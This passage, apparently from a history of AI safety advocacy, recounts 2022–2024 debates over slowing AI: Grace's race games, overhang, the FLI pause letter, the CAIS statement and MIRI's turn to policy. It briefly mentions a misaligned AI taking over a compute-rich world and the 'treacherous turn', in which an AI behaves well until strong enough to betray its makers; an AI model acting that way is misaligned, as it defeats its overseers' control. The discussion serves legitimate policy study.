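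Congressional staff were less exposed because they work for individual members and the president cannot dismiss them. Horizon's Republican placements show that it had not become purely Democratic. Other experts moved to companies. ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* notes that Chhabra became head of national security policy at Anthropic.

Hostility to the funders had also grown. In 2026 the New York Post promoted a report by the conservative Bull Moose Project. The report claimed that a network around Coefficient Giving had already spent $5.9 billion, and that more than $611 million had gone to political candidates, "dark money" groups and AI safety organisations. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* called the Post's account deceptive. Combining political donations with research grants in one total does make it hard to tell how much anyone spent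 on politics.

CSET still describes itself as non-partisan, but some of its staff take sides in public. In the spring of 2026, CSET promoted an article in which one of its researchers, Sam Bresnick, argued that relaxing the limits on chip sales to China would undermine America's long-term technological advantage.

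## The 2022 argument over slowing AI down

While the experts Open Philanthropy funded were finding jobs in Washington, other people in the safety community began to argue over whether anyone should try to slow AI development. Most of them had avoided the subject until then, including many who expected AI to kill everyone. In 2022 several of them asked why, and the answers concerned the community's friendships as much as its opinion of governments.

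### A "quasi-taboo"

The LessWrong user lc (2022) raised the question of slowing AI down through a comparison with Israel and Iran in *What an actually pessimistic containment strategy looks like*. Israel builds missile defences against a possible Iranian nuclear attack, lc pointed out, but is too small to rely on them, so it also tries to delay the Iranian programme through sanctions, sabotage and attempts to get nuclear scientists to defect. The objection that Iran will get the bomb eventually would not impress an Israeli strategist, because every day Iran doesn't have one is a gain.

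In this comparison, technical alignment research is the missile defence. Many people on LessWrong thought advanced AI would be worse than an Iranian bomb, and some had almost no hope for alignment research. lc expected them to be eager to persuade leading AI researchers to stop, and was surprised to learn informally that such thinking was "quasi-taboo".

lc was proposing conversations with researchers, which is a long way from lobbying a legislature, and had already tried one. EleutherAI, a non-profit collective, released large language models for anyone to use, although many of its members accepted the argument that AI was dangerous. lc went to the group's chat server and argued politely with several of them for about an hour. Some conceded that publishing a particular technical post had been a bad idea, and some admitted to a perhaps unhealthy interest in publishing impressive work however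 dangerous it was. lc did not know whether the conversation had any lasting effect, and wanted somebody to found an institution that could test different approaches and help people who quit to find other careers.

One friendly conversation with people who already agreed about the danger is weak evidence. A commenter warned that the same approach would go badly at DeepMind, and lc accepted that it would need changing. Another commenter pointed out that the researchers who worry most are the easiest to persuade, so a successful campaign might leave AI to people who don't worry at all. lc doubted that the worried researchers were restraining their colleagues much.

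Readers also disagreed over whether the idea was "taboo". One said that people had been discussing it with him for five years. Another reported feeling inhibited just thinking about it, and compared this to being asked by a shop assistant about a large purchase of canned food early in the pandemic. lc then apparently withdrew the word but still reported "a lot of weird resistance". The post became one of the forum's more popular ones, and a reader wondered whether the consensus against the idea had ever been real or people had held back because they thought everyone else opposed it. The same doubt applies to the "wide consensus" that Flynn had reported in 2017.

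One commenter, who had argued for years against antagonising AI companies, explained the reasoning by comparing AI with fossil fuels. Governments find it hard to limit fossil fuels even though climate scientists nearly all agree about the harm. It would be harder still if there were no climate scientists and the only acknowledged experts were petroleum engineers and oil executives. The commenter thought AI was in that position, and that the best remedy was to convince people inside the industry, which meant not calling for bans, "at least not yet".

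The commenter had since changed sides, partly because the likely date of AGI had moved from about 2040 to about 2030, and partly because they doubted that bans would become easier to get as the danger became more obvious. The earlier strategy was reasonable, but like Flynn's advice to wait, it depended on somebody recognising when to stop waiting.

Another reader said that people who worked on AI governance feared a record of grassroots agitation might make officials trust them less. They hoped officials would turn to them in an emergency, as governments had turned to epidemiologists before ordering lockdowns. The reader was not sure this was true, but it fits the strategy behind the fellowships and think tanks.

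### Alexander's "fossil fuel community"

Scott Alexander published *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* on 8 August 2022, and the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) released a recording the next day. He asked readers to imagine that oil companies and environmental activists belonged to a single "fossil fuel community", with Exxon working on fossil fuel capabilities and Greenpeace on fossil fuel safety. Everyone would go to the same parties, and Greta Thunberg might get bored of protesting and become a coal baron.

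Alexander thought this was how AI safety already worked. Two of the biggest safety teams were at DeepMind and OpenAI, the two biggest developers. This arrangement makes sense if safety and progress go together, as they do for engineers who design aeroplanes and also keep them from crashing. It makes much less sense to someone who thinks that AI could end the world, that nobody knows how to control it, and that delay is the best hope.

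Alexander then described what a less friendly movement might do without breaking the law. Its members might frown at a friend who took a job building AI, or they might campaign for regulation. They would not need to trust the government to regulate wisely, because burdensome rules would also hamper the industry. Alexander, a fierce critic of the FDA, acknowledged that regulators sometimes fail, but he thought the European Union's ban on genetically modified crops and American restrictions on nuclear power had effectively stopped those industries.

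He also gave reasons against slowing AI, which Katja Grace later summarized as three. A campaign by the safety community would mostly slow the friendlier, more careful American companies, so reckless developers would get to dangerous AI first. Avoiding this would take worldwide agreement, including with large, frightening countries that are hard to talk to. A campaign would also betray the AI developers who were friends of the safety community and whose goodwill helped ensure that their companies took safety seriously.

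The argument from friendship is a more personal form of the older worry that developers would stop cooperating. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher whom Grace quoted, combined it with pessimism about politics. He expected a campaign for regulation to fail because voters, politicians and businesses all like technology that creates jobs and cures diseases. He thought it would also lead AI researchers to see safety researchers as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites". Alexander's two examples answer the first point well, since governments had restricted nuclear power and genetically modified crops despite the jobs and other benefits. They don't answer the second, because anyone who invents a way to make AI safe needs AI companies to use it, whereas Greenpeace never needed nuclear engineers to adopt its research.

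### Two standards of ambition

Grace replied on 22 December 2022 with a long essay for AI Impacts, *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She had spent months asking people why they dismissed the idea, and thought most of their reasons were at least partly wrong. She did not claim that any particular attempt to slow AI would be wise, but she thought "probably" was a sensible first guess, and that people around her guessed "of course not" and then stopped thinking about it. She used "slowing down" broadly, to include a general fall in funding, a shift of researchers towards safer kinds of AI, and a halt to some kinds of work until people were confident the work was safe.

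Grace began with an imaginary conversation. One group proposes to save the world by designing a godlike, perfectly good AI. Told that this sounds ambitious, they answer that it is important and that they are very smart. After a decade and a half, they give up. Others then suggest stopping the dangerous AI, and the first group calls this delusional because it would require coordinating a lot of people. Grace thought that if Yudkowsky had treated technical obstacles the way his successors treated political ones, he would have given up on alignment in 2005.

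Yudkowsky had explained the difference in 2006 by arguing that slowing a technology takes far more people than building one. This was a fair reason to try the technical work first, but a much weaker one after people had tried for fifteen years and despaired. In 2022 Yudkowsky still thought that if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, Facebook would destroy the world about a year later. Grace replied that a year might be well worth having. Safety research would continue, relations between countries might improve, and public opinion can change quickly when a lot of new evidence arrives, as it did in February 2020. She also saw no reason to assume that a year was the most anyone could gain, since regulation and public distaste often delay a technology for much longer.

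### Restraint without a world government

To show that restraint is ordinary, Grace listed valuable technologies that people had slowed over safety or ethical concerns. The list included vaccines, nuclear power, human cloning, fracking, geoengineering, genetically modified food, and gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a wild population. In the early days of recombinant DNA, researchers organised a moratorium and then agreed at the Asilomar Conference to prohibit certain experiments. A man in China who edited babies' genes went to prison. Countries had left human genetic engineering alone even though it could have made them more competitive, and as far as Grace knew, they had done so without an explicit agreement.

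She added that valuable technologies often develop slowly even when nobody opposes them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but no one seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, at a time when bacterial illness was killing roughly 300,000 Americans a year. She concluded that economic pressure is weaker than people tend to think.

The list is persuasive about new technologies but less so about established ones. In the LessWrong discussion of her essay, a reader explained that governments could restrict modified crops without much immediate cost because the crops were new, but struggled to restrict fossil fuels because the whole economy already ran on them. In 2022 AI was still more like the crops. If the reader was right, waiting would make AI harder to restrict as more businesses came to depend on it, a drawback missing from the arguments for patience.

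Grace also thought people pictured coordination too narrowly, as a treaty that every country signs and then wants to break. People all over the world coordinate on not eating sand because hardly anyone would benefit from it. They avoid wearing Victorian clothes in the street, though many find them beautiful, because it would look odd. Norms about acceptable speech can spread even if few people believe in them, because those who fail to enforce them also risk punishment. By analogy, if building advanced AI would almost certainly kill the builder, accurate information might be enough to stop it. If the danger were less clear, stigma and a patchwork of similar national laws might still help a lot.

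The sand example is the weakest of these. Another LessWrong reader pointed out that nobody is tempted by sand, whereas each slightly better AI system usually brings real benefits and does no great harm. Nobody can tell in advance at what level of ability the danger begins. If 99 laboratories think the next step is too risky and one does not, that one can take it. Information alone is therefore not enough, and stigma or law has to restrain the most optimistic developer. Human gene editing is a better precedent because somebody did defy the norm against it, and a government punished him.

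### When racing makes sense

Alexander's first objection assumed that AI development is an arms race, and Grace tested this with simple games. Two players each own ten units of property and decide whether to build a weapon, which costs one unit. A player who builds alone takes everything the other owns, for a net gain of nine. If both build, each loses one unit. Each player does better by building, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither built.

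She then supposed that what they are building might destroy everything both players own. With a 50 per cent chance of disaster, her rules give you the following average results:

| | The other player holds back | The other player builds |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0 | −10 |
| You build | −1 | −6 |

If you build alone, you have an even chance of gaining nine or losing eleven, which averages −1. If both of you build, you have an even chance of losing one or losing eleven, which averages −6. So you do better to hold back if the other player holds back, and to build if the other player builds. Either outcome is stable once both players expect it, and in this game an agreement to hold back needs no enforcement.

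The same rules apply to any chance of disaster, *p*. Building alone is worth 9 − 20*p*. Building alongside a rival is worth −1 − 10*p*, and holding back while the rival builds is worth −10. If the chance of disaster is below 45 per cent, building is always the better choice. Between 45 and 90 per cent, it is better to do whatever the other player does, and above 90 per cent it is better never to build.

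Grace stressed that she had made up the figures, and that human extinction is far worse than ten times the cost of a research project. Suppose extinction is a loss of 100 units for each player instead of ten. A player whose rival is holding back should then hold back once the chance of disaster passes about 8 per cent. But a player whose rival is already building should build unless the chance exceeds 90 per cent, since in this game a second builder adds nothing to the danger. Fear of extinction is therefore much better at preventing a race than at stopping one. This gives people who worried about alerting governments a reason to warn governments early, before they believe that a rival has begun.

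Grace also built a more complicated model, in which each player divides its effort between safety and speed, and some of its safety work also protects the other player. In her example, uncontrolled AI has only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom and another 7 per cent chance of locking in a mediocre future. Your rival is somewhat more likely than you to misuse a victory and is putting everything into speed. If you do the same, you have a 50 per cent chance of winning. If you put everything into safety, you are certain to lose. Yet if half of your safety work carries over to your rival, working only on safety is the best choice in the model, although most people would probably say you should race. Certain defeat by a rival who benefits from half your safety work is better than an even chance of winning when neither side has taken precautions.

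Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model left out the possibility that a rival would use another team's safety methods, since each team's precautions protected only its own project. Grace's result depends on the rival using those methods, and the friends with whom she discussed it doubted that a foreign government would. They also thought the rival might have worse values or use its power more foolishly. She accepted that the answer depended on such details, and claimed only that the case for going faster was far from obvious.

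### Friendship and "defection"

Some people in the safety community called campaigning against AI companies "defecting", the game theory term for breaking a cooperative arrangement for one's own advantage. Grace thought calling it that prejudged the question. She argued that AI researchers presumably don't want to destroy the world, so someone who asks for caution is helping them get what they want. In her view, AI researchers also have no moral right to endanger everyone else. She found it strange that safety researchers "cooperated" by keeping quiet about their real interests, while the companies cooperated by going ahead with the dangerous work. If people were actually worried that developers would retaliate, she wanted them to say "we might get punished".

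This turns the argument based on friendship into a prediction about how developers would react. Grace had some evidence that many would be sympathetic. In a survey of machine learning researchers, the median respondent seemed to put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at between 5 and 10 per cent. But a researcher may agree that the risk is real and still resent a law that stops her project. One LessWrong commenter observed that most AI companies spent almost nothing on these risks, and thought that even at the more careful companies, the influential staff were extremely keen to race, "at least to near the brink of catastrophe". The commenter concluded that getting companies to allow safety tests would be much easier than getting them to stop.

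Grace also questioned who "we" referred to. If campaigning would ruin the safety community's relations with AI developers, people outside the community could campaign instead. If the United States would gladly slow down but feared China, China was in an excellent position to propose that both slow down, and someone could explain this to people in China. She had recently written to about a thousand machine learning researchers in Asia, and perhaps a hundred had replied.

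Grace's suggestion about outsiders depends on them understanding the danger. She had never had trouble explaining it to strangers, including many Uber drivers, and a make-up artist had once given her a long rant about it. Andrew Critch, who had left MIRI for academia around 2017, said that he had been making the same point ever since and that LessWrong had received it badly. Others called this unfair, because the whole field of AI governance assumed that outsiders could understand the risk. One reader reported that friends and family thought the idea was crazy.

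One sceptical commenter argued that public sympathy mattered less than the opinion of scientists and officials, most of whom found the risk too speculative to outweigh the benefits of AI. The commenter said that Barack Obama, near the end of his presidency, asked his scientific advisers about Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and concluded that he could ignore it because the threat was not immediate. The story is second-hand, but if it is true, a US president heard the warning and neither started a race nor proposed a law. That counts against both the fear that alerting governments would start a race and the hope that a warning would be enough to make them act.

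### The motives Grace suspected

Grace suspected that some people also had less admirable reasons for rejecting the idea. Advanced AI might cure ageing, so anyone who expects this has a selfish reason to want it within their lifetime. Building a mind out of mathematics is fascinating, and people want to be part of it. Opposing a technology makes people look like Luddites, which is painful for those who love technology, and obstructing someone else's work is unpleasant. She also thought the phrase "slow down AI" made people think of terrorism or sabotage, when it could mean something as dull as asking laboratories to agree on when to pause.

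She based this on conversations, and people with bad motives can still have sound arguments. Her most useful suspicion was that people treat any force that isn't zero as if it were unlimited. They dismiss a law as worthless if it wouldn't stop every dangerous project, and they count a temporary delay as no delay at all. Grace said this might be unfair, but it fits Yudkowsky's 2006 case against legislation quite well. A law that most but not all developers obeyed could still postpone the disaster if it stopped the best-funded ones.

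She also dismissed the worry about incompetent regulators, because ignorant officials slow down whole industries every day, usually by accident.

### The overhang objection

Rohin Shah, who had earlier defended AI governance researchers in the discussion about Covid, thought slowing AI could make it more dangerous. One of his reasons was overhang, a stock of unused resources that builds up while people hold back.

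Suppose a government bans training more powerful AI systems for two years but does nothing about chips or research. If the cost of computing halves in that time, a developer can buy twice as much for the same money when the ban ends. If researchers also halve the computing their methods need every eight months, their algorithms become eight times as efficient. The first system after the ban could then use the equivalent of 16 times as much computing as the last one before it. Without the ban, developers would have built several intermediate systems, and people could have learned from the failures of each. Shah also worried that it would be easier for a misaligned AI to take over a world that already had so much computing power and such efficient algorithms.

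The size of the overhang depends on what the government restricts. A limit on chip production would reduce it, and so would a general loss of interest in AI, since fewer people would be working on algorithms. A ban on only the largest training runs is more likely to create an overhang, because researchers would still have good reason to find methods that need less compute. Even then, the two years might be worth the jump if safety researchers made enough progress, but perhaps not if they can learn little without studying the more advanced systems. Grace had considered this possibility and some other advantages of fast progress, and said she knew of no decisive analysis either way.

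Shah also thought attempts to slow AI would penalise the most safety-conscious developers. If the public demanded limits on companies that said they were building AGI, the limits might miss companies that dismissed the danger and said they were only building powerful tools. A carefully drafted law could reduce this problem by regulating computing power or dangerous abilities, whatever a company calls its product. Finally, Shah had limited time and thought he could do more good by working on alignment techniques. He presented this as a personal reason, though many others in the community could have said the same.

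### Allies and honest discussion

In LessWrong's later review of the best posts of 2022, one reviewer ranked Grace's essay among the most important and recalled that many people had adopted slowing AI as a goal around the time it came out. Three months after the essay, the Future of Life Institute published its open letter calling for a pause. However, the reviewer had been very hesitant about an early draft and thought that later events had partly justified the hesitation.

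The reviewer believed that technology had been the main cause of humanity's success, so people should need very strong reasons to oppose any of it. But the arguments winning support for slowing AI were mostly about lost jobs, copyright, disinformation and damage to romantic relationships. Anyone who found those sufficient would have to oppose a great deal of other technology too. The reviewer felt tempted to ally with people who cared about these issues but not extinction, and thought that might even be a good idea, but that it was hard to stay in an alliance without confusing your allies' beliefs with your own. The reviewer feared that once the subject became a public advocacy issue, it was too late for a sane discussion of these drawbacks.

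This is the old worry that politics damages a community's thinking, voiced by someone who had watched the change happen. In this one person's impression, safety advocates felt pressure to back arguments they did not believe, which is close to what Yudkowsky had warned about in 2007.

Alliances can also fail by winning a law that does nothing about the risk of extinction from AI. In the discussion of Grace's essay, one reader suggested working with existing movements for privacy and inclusion, which already opposed the direction of AI development. Another replied that campaigners who think extinction is nonsense will ask for privacy rules and have no reason to fight for a limit on how much computing power a company uses. The first reader said the movements he knew did not fit this description. The disagreement is partly about facts, since some data-rights campaigners do want to ban training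 on people's data, which would slow many developers whatever the motive.

### Carlsmith's case for restraint

By 2026 the argument had moved on from whether anyone should discuss restraint to how it could work. In March, Joe Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) argued for a serious attempt to make restraint possible. Carlsmith works at Anthropic, a leading AI company, but was speaking only for himself. He called for much stricter regulation of companies like his own, which is some evidence against the prediction that such calls would make everyone in the industry an enemy.

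Carlsmith built on Grace's games with an example in which the chance of extinction is 50 per cent if your country rushes to build superintelligent AI, 60 per cent if its rival gets there first, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. If the rival is rushing, you have reason to rush as well. If the rival is holding back, rushing raises the risk from 10 to 50 per cent, which is probably too much to accept for the sake of winning. He compared this to a stag hunt, a game in which each hunter will join in as long as he expects the others to. Being certain that a rival will race can therefore help cause the race. He added that a government that does not believe in the danger may rush whatever anyone else does.

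He also tried to work out how much delay would be worthwhile. About 0.75 per cent of people die every year, and he put the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from other causes at about 0.1 per cent. Assuming safe superintelligence would end both, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. The lower figure applies to someone who cares mainly about civilisation's survival, and the higher one to someone who cares mainly about people alive today. Carlsmith thought safety researchers could easily reduce the risk by that much each year for at least a few years, though perhaps not for decades.

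He was fairly hopeful about regulation within one country. A company could be required to submit evidence of safety to a neutral regulator, as operators of nuclear power stations do, and to wait for approval before proceeding. He thought agreements between rival countries would be much harder, partly because inspectors can count large data centres but can't easily see research on algorithms. Carlsmith cited an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a leader that had paused in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Preventing research on algorithms everywhere might require frightening levels of surveillance.

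To approve a new American system, international inspectors would need to know how it worked, and American officials would assume that any Chinese inspectors were passing the secrets home. Giving one country or one project control of advanced AI would avoid this problem but concentrate power dangerously, which was Carlsmith's greatest concern. Restraint might also let authoritarian countries catch up.

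Carlsmith was therefore unsure whether some policies would do good or harm, much as Open Philanthropy had been in 2020, but he concluded that governments should now develop the ability to slow AI development and decide later how much to use it. *An AI slowdown is better than a pause*, a LessWrong post written after widely publicised alignment failures at OpenAI and Anthropic, similarly favours slowing development over halting it.

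Carlsmith disagreed, however, with people who wanted the safety community to work on almost nothing except restraint. Yudkowsky and Soares had come close to that position. They thought present-day humans should not attempt technical alignment at all, and should first find ways to make people more intelligent. MIRI's leaders had once relied on mathematics because political restraint seemed hopeless, but they turned to restraint after the mathematical work came to seem hopeless. Carlsmith thought that relying entirely on an international ban was as much of a mistake as dismissing one, because in many plausible futures, with or without a long pause, better alignment techniques would decide whether people survived.

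## The turn to public advocacy in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, three weeks before Grace published her essay. Within months, people who had spent years avoiding publicity were circulating open letters, writing for magazines and answering senators' questions.

ChatGPT also undermined an old reason for ignoring the public. One LessWrong user recalled that in the early 2000s, people in the community thought insight mattered far more than resources, so they imagined a brilliant individual building AGI in a basement. Advocates could not lobby a legislature about an unknown person. By 2023, the likely builders were a few well-known companies whose products anyone could try. In *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023), Andrew Critch credited OpenAI with reducing the risk overall, mainly because its products were useful and fallible enough for society to argue about AI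 in concrete terms.

### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) made the first big public demand in late March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. In an open letter, which Stein-Perlman (2023) posted on the EA Forum as *FLI open letter*, FLI asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly.

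Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 early signatories of the open letter, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of the AI companies Stability AI and Conjecture. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023) announced the support of Bengio, Mila's founder and one of the most respected scientists in the field.

The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (31 March 2023) described the reaction to the letter as "intense". FLI thought the letter had voiced "a huge undercurrent of concern" among researchers, business leaders, policymakers and the public. FLI had not been ready for all the attention. Somebody shared the letter on social media before the embargo ended, and pranksters added false names to the list of signatories.

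FLI also had to define "more powerful than GPT-4". It suggested measuring a system's power by the computation used to train it, and said a pause could apply above some threshold. It told people who feared that other countries would catch up that six months was too short for that, and that very few developers could train such systems anyway. This is a good defence of a six-month pause, but FLI admitted that the rules it wanted governments to adopt would take longer to arrange. A pause long enough to arrange them would also have given rivals more time to catch up.

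No leading company paused. According to The Guardian (2023), FLI's co-founder Max Tegmark said six months later that he had never expected the letter to stop them, and that executives were stuck in a "race to the bottom". By then more than 30,000 people had signed it. Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) listed developments since March: the European Union had strengthened its draft AI law, Congress had held hearings on large-scale risks, the White House had called emergency meetings, and polls had found widespread public concern. In one of these, a Reuters/Ipsos poll published in May, 61 per cent of Americans said AI could threaten civilisation.

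FLI's letter gave journalists and legislators a specific proposal to ask about. FLI claimed that the letter "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk", but that probably overstates its effect, since ChatGPT had already made AI front-page news and GPT-4 would have alarmed some people without the letter.

### Yudkowsky in Time and the one-sentence statement

Yudkowsky did not sign the letter, because he thought it asked for too little. In an article for Time on 29 March, he called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armed forces. He wanted states to track the chips used for training and to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

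In 2006 Yudkowsky had dismissed plans that fail if a single group defects, but he now proposed such a plan because he had lost hope that a small team would solve the technical problem first. He even proposed air strikes to stop defectors, which made his article easy to caricature.

The reception surprised his colleagues. According to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, the article was Time's most visited page for a week, and many non-specialists reacted quite reasonably when they first heard about the danger. This conflicted with his fire alarm essay, in which he had expected worry about AGI to remain embarrassing until very late.

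The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco non-profit led by the researcher Dan Hendrycks, took a different approach on 30 May. It published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, along with Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and hundreds of other scientists and public figures.

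CAIS's statement named no policy, so people who disagreed about licensing or a pause could both sign it. At least for legislation, this avoided the uncertainty about whether an intervention would help or harm, which had held back Open Philanthropy. But the statement gave the officials it convinced no guidance on what to do next. It is also weak evidence that AI companies would tolerate campaigns against them, because the three chief executives who signed it endorsed a concern without accepting any limit on their work. None of them had signed FLI's letter, which asked AI labs to pause some of their work.

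MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, thought the statement and the public warnings from Hinton and Bengio had been pivotal in changing opinion, including among machine learning researchers. Later in 2023 he attended one of the Senate's private forums on AI. Chuck Schumer opened it by asking attendees for their "p(doom)", the community's slang for the probability that AI ends in catastrophe, while senators and their staff took notes. Bourgon wrote that MIRI would not have predicted this at the start of the year.

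### The British taskforce and summit

The British government acted faster than most. In April 2023 the technology investor Ian Hogarth argued in the Financial Times that the world had to slow down the race to "God-like AI". That month the government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI models, and in June it chose Hogarth to lead it.

Rishi Sunak then hosted a summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration acknowledging that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, whose job was to test powerful systems and study their dangers.

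These events count against the strongest version of the incompetence claim, since a government recruited technical experts and set up a new institution within months. They also show that a warning about extinction could lead a government to study safety. But Britain was not a leading contender to build the most powerful AI, so its response is weaker evidence of how the American or Chinese government would react to such a warning. The declaration was not binding, and testing a system is much easier than stopping a company from releasing it.

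### Was anyone ready?

Flynn had advised effective altruists in 2017 to prepare for a large mobilisation at short notice. By the summer of 2023, the time for it seemed to have come. In *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* (2023), a first-time poster on LessWrong who had been reading the forum for ten years asked why nobody had spent the 2010s training spokespeople, funding advocates and writing material for ordinary readers. The poster thought that twenty years was long enough to put a generation of people into policy jobs, as the Federalist Society had done with conservative lawyers in the United States.

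Hendrycks said that he had seen the change coming in 2022. He expected AI systems' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, to pass a level at which Google would see AI as a threat to its search business. Before ChatGPT came out, he also went to a rich person's party and met well-connected people who were becoming much more anxious about AI. So he cut back his technical work and started writing for the public and for experts outside the safety community.

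He finished a paper on how natural selection might favour AI systems over people, then held it back for months so that it would appear after GPT-4. He remarked that the natural selection story apparently polled much better than the "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well until it is strong enough to betray its makers. He also began a textbook because he thought people could only become experts on extreme AI risk by living in Berkeley.

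CAIS also ran a competition for short arguments about AI risk. Hendrycks said it had failed to crowdsource good writing, though he used some entries in a later overview of catastrophic risks. One of the organisers recalled that the competition was very controversial on LessWrong because it seemed too political, and that the controversy discouraged people who wanted to do advocacy. The organiser thought norms against political content were fair on a research forum, but noted that many LessWrong users had since decided that advocacy was useful or necessary.

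Another reply came from a researcher at an industry laboratory, almost certainly Rohin Shah, because he was answering a commenter who asked whether Shah could have done better than joining DeepMind in 2020. He had expected alignment to become mainstream and the quality of discussion to fall when it did. He didn't think he could improve the public debate much, so he had planned to advise people who made important decisions, and he was pleased with how that had gone. But the speed of the change surprised him. He had assumed that the community could ask for more as it gradually convinced more people, and said that if he had foreseen a sudden shift he would have wanted "more 'huge asks' ready in advance".

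Shah's regret differs from the original poster's in that Shah wanted more ambitious proposals and did not think researchers should have become publicists. It also exposes a weakness in the plan to wait. People who expect concern to grow gradually can put off drafting a bold proposal until the public is nearly ready for it, but if concern arrives suddenly, they have to start drafting when legislators are already asking for one. Muehlhauser published his twelve ideas nearly three weeks after the pause letter became public, and by his own account none was ready to implement.

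The LessWrong user plex, who had spent two and a half years organising volunteers to build an introductory website on AI safety, thought the movement had "dropped the ball pretty hard on basic prep" because it had many thinkers and few people who got things done. He said the thinkers had little faith in public discussion and had sometimes discouraged others from broad outreach. Another user remembered people at MIRI and LessWrong resisting any attempt at mass persuasion. Both accounts are memories without dates or examples, but the dispute over the writing competition is a case of what they describe.

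Others thought the question was unfair. One pointed out that the community had been tiny, that any list of policy requests would have become outdated every couple of years, and that for fifteen years voters had cared far more about the economy and health care. Leopold Aschenbrenner estimated in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* that there were 300 alignment researchers in the world and perhaps 100,000 people working to make AI more capable. Turning some of those 300 into campaigners would have taken them away from research, and most had no particular talent for campaigning. But the community could have looked outside its researchers for experienced campaigners, who could have learned the basic argument fairly quickly.

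One commenter rejected the premise. AI risk had become a respectable worry, newspapers were writing sympathetic articles, and the British government was paying for safety research. This had happened despite the November 2022 collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, one of effective altruism's biggest donors. The commenter credited twenty years of groundwork by rationalists and effective altruists, and thought that only someone who considered strict international treaties essential could call 2023 an utter failure.

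The commenter is partly right. CAIS could hardly have collected those signatures in a few months without the previous decade of discussions with AI developers about extinction. However, that groundwork consisted of arguments and acquaintances, which were more useful for collecting signatures than for passing a bill. The British funding, the commenter's best example of government action, also went to research rather than regulation.

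The community was better prepared in Washington than most LessWrong readers knew. Someone who had worked there for about a year and a half knew 10 to 20 people in AI policy fairly well and had met about 100, most of whom had been in the field since before 2022. Many had ordinary jobs in think tanks or government and rarely wrote on LessWrong. They generally put the chance of extinction at 0.5 to 10 per cent, while people on the forum put it at 30 per cent or more, so they cared more about a policy's effects if humanity survived. The same person counted the export controls on chips among their successes.

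Flynn's advice to take government jobs had worked fairly well, but his mobilisation had not. The officials and analysts were in place but had no agreed programme and no public movement behind them. *Raising the voices that actually count*, an angry post on the EA Forum, asked who was organising the marches, the flyers and the advertisements, and why ordinary people did not seem welcome to sign the open letters. It is unclear whether starting earlier would have helped, because an organised campaign in 2018 might have failed or done harm.

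### MIRI starts again

MIRI changed course most completely. In December 2020, Nate Soares wrote that the research programme MIRI had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". For the next two years, MIRI looked for better ideas and published explanations of why it was so pessimistic. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then impressed some of its staff more than they had expected. In a poll of most of its researchers in autumn 2023, the median estimate was that AGI would arrive in nine years.

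Bourgon announced the new strategy in January 2024. MIRI would prioritize policy and communications over research, though it would continue some alignment work. It wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans until people understood far more about how to control it. He explained that MIRI had less hope of a technical solution and more hope of persuading people. Even so, he wrote that policy work was "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to succeed.

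If governments would not stop AI development now, MIRI wanted them to at least build an "off switch", meaning the laws, international agreements and control over computing power they would need to stop a dangerous project or the whole field later. Muehlhauser had wanted something similar in 2023. Bourgon thought that even unsuccessful efforts might lay the groundwork for a stronger response after a serious but survivable accident.

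The old doubts about officials' competence remained. MIRI trusted governments to stop AI development but was much less confident that they could judge when to restart it. In a footnote, Bourgon worried that regulators would find it hard to tell when it had become safe to resume. One attraction of Soares's plan to enhance human intelligence first was that its success would be much easier to recognise.

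In May 2024, Gretta Duleba, MIRI's communications manager, explained that the organization wanted to "shut it down", meaning the development of advanced AI, because it thought nothing less would prevent disaster. She expected compromise to weaken most AI legislation, so she wanted to convince policymakers that building such AI would kill everyone, including their own children. MIRI hoped to reach officials' advisers, particularly those with experience in national security, whom others in the community had been afraid to alert.

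Duleba rejected advice from several people to be more diplomatic and avoid seeming weird. She wrote that many organisations were already trying the pragmatic approach, and that many of their staff privately agreed with MIRI but gave the public a "watered-down version". She also thought that audiences could tell when someone was manipulating them, and that only the full argument could justify such drastic measures. MIRI accepted that some people might stop inviting it to meetings.

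This policy addresses the fear that politics ruins a community's honesty better than the fear of losing allies. MIRI could campaign without claiming to care about issues it thought secondary, but it gave up the bargains through which most laws pass, and an off switch would require many of them. MIRI also left protests to other groups, although some of its staff took part as individuals. It wanted to find spokespeople besides Yudkowsky.

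Not everyone at MIRI agreed with the change. Lisa Thiergart supported a short-term push for regulation but thought that MIRI's advantage over other groups was in research. She wanted MIRI to help develop safety standards and ways to measure compliance, and to make technical arguments to government scientists and laboratory managers. She expected this to have more effect over the next one to three years than hoping for substantial regulation. Her plan would have produced some of the detailed proposals that were missing in 2023.

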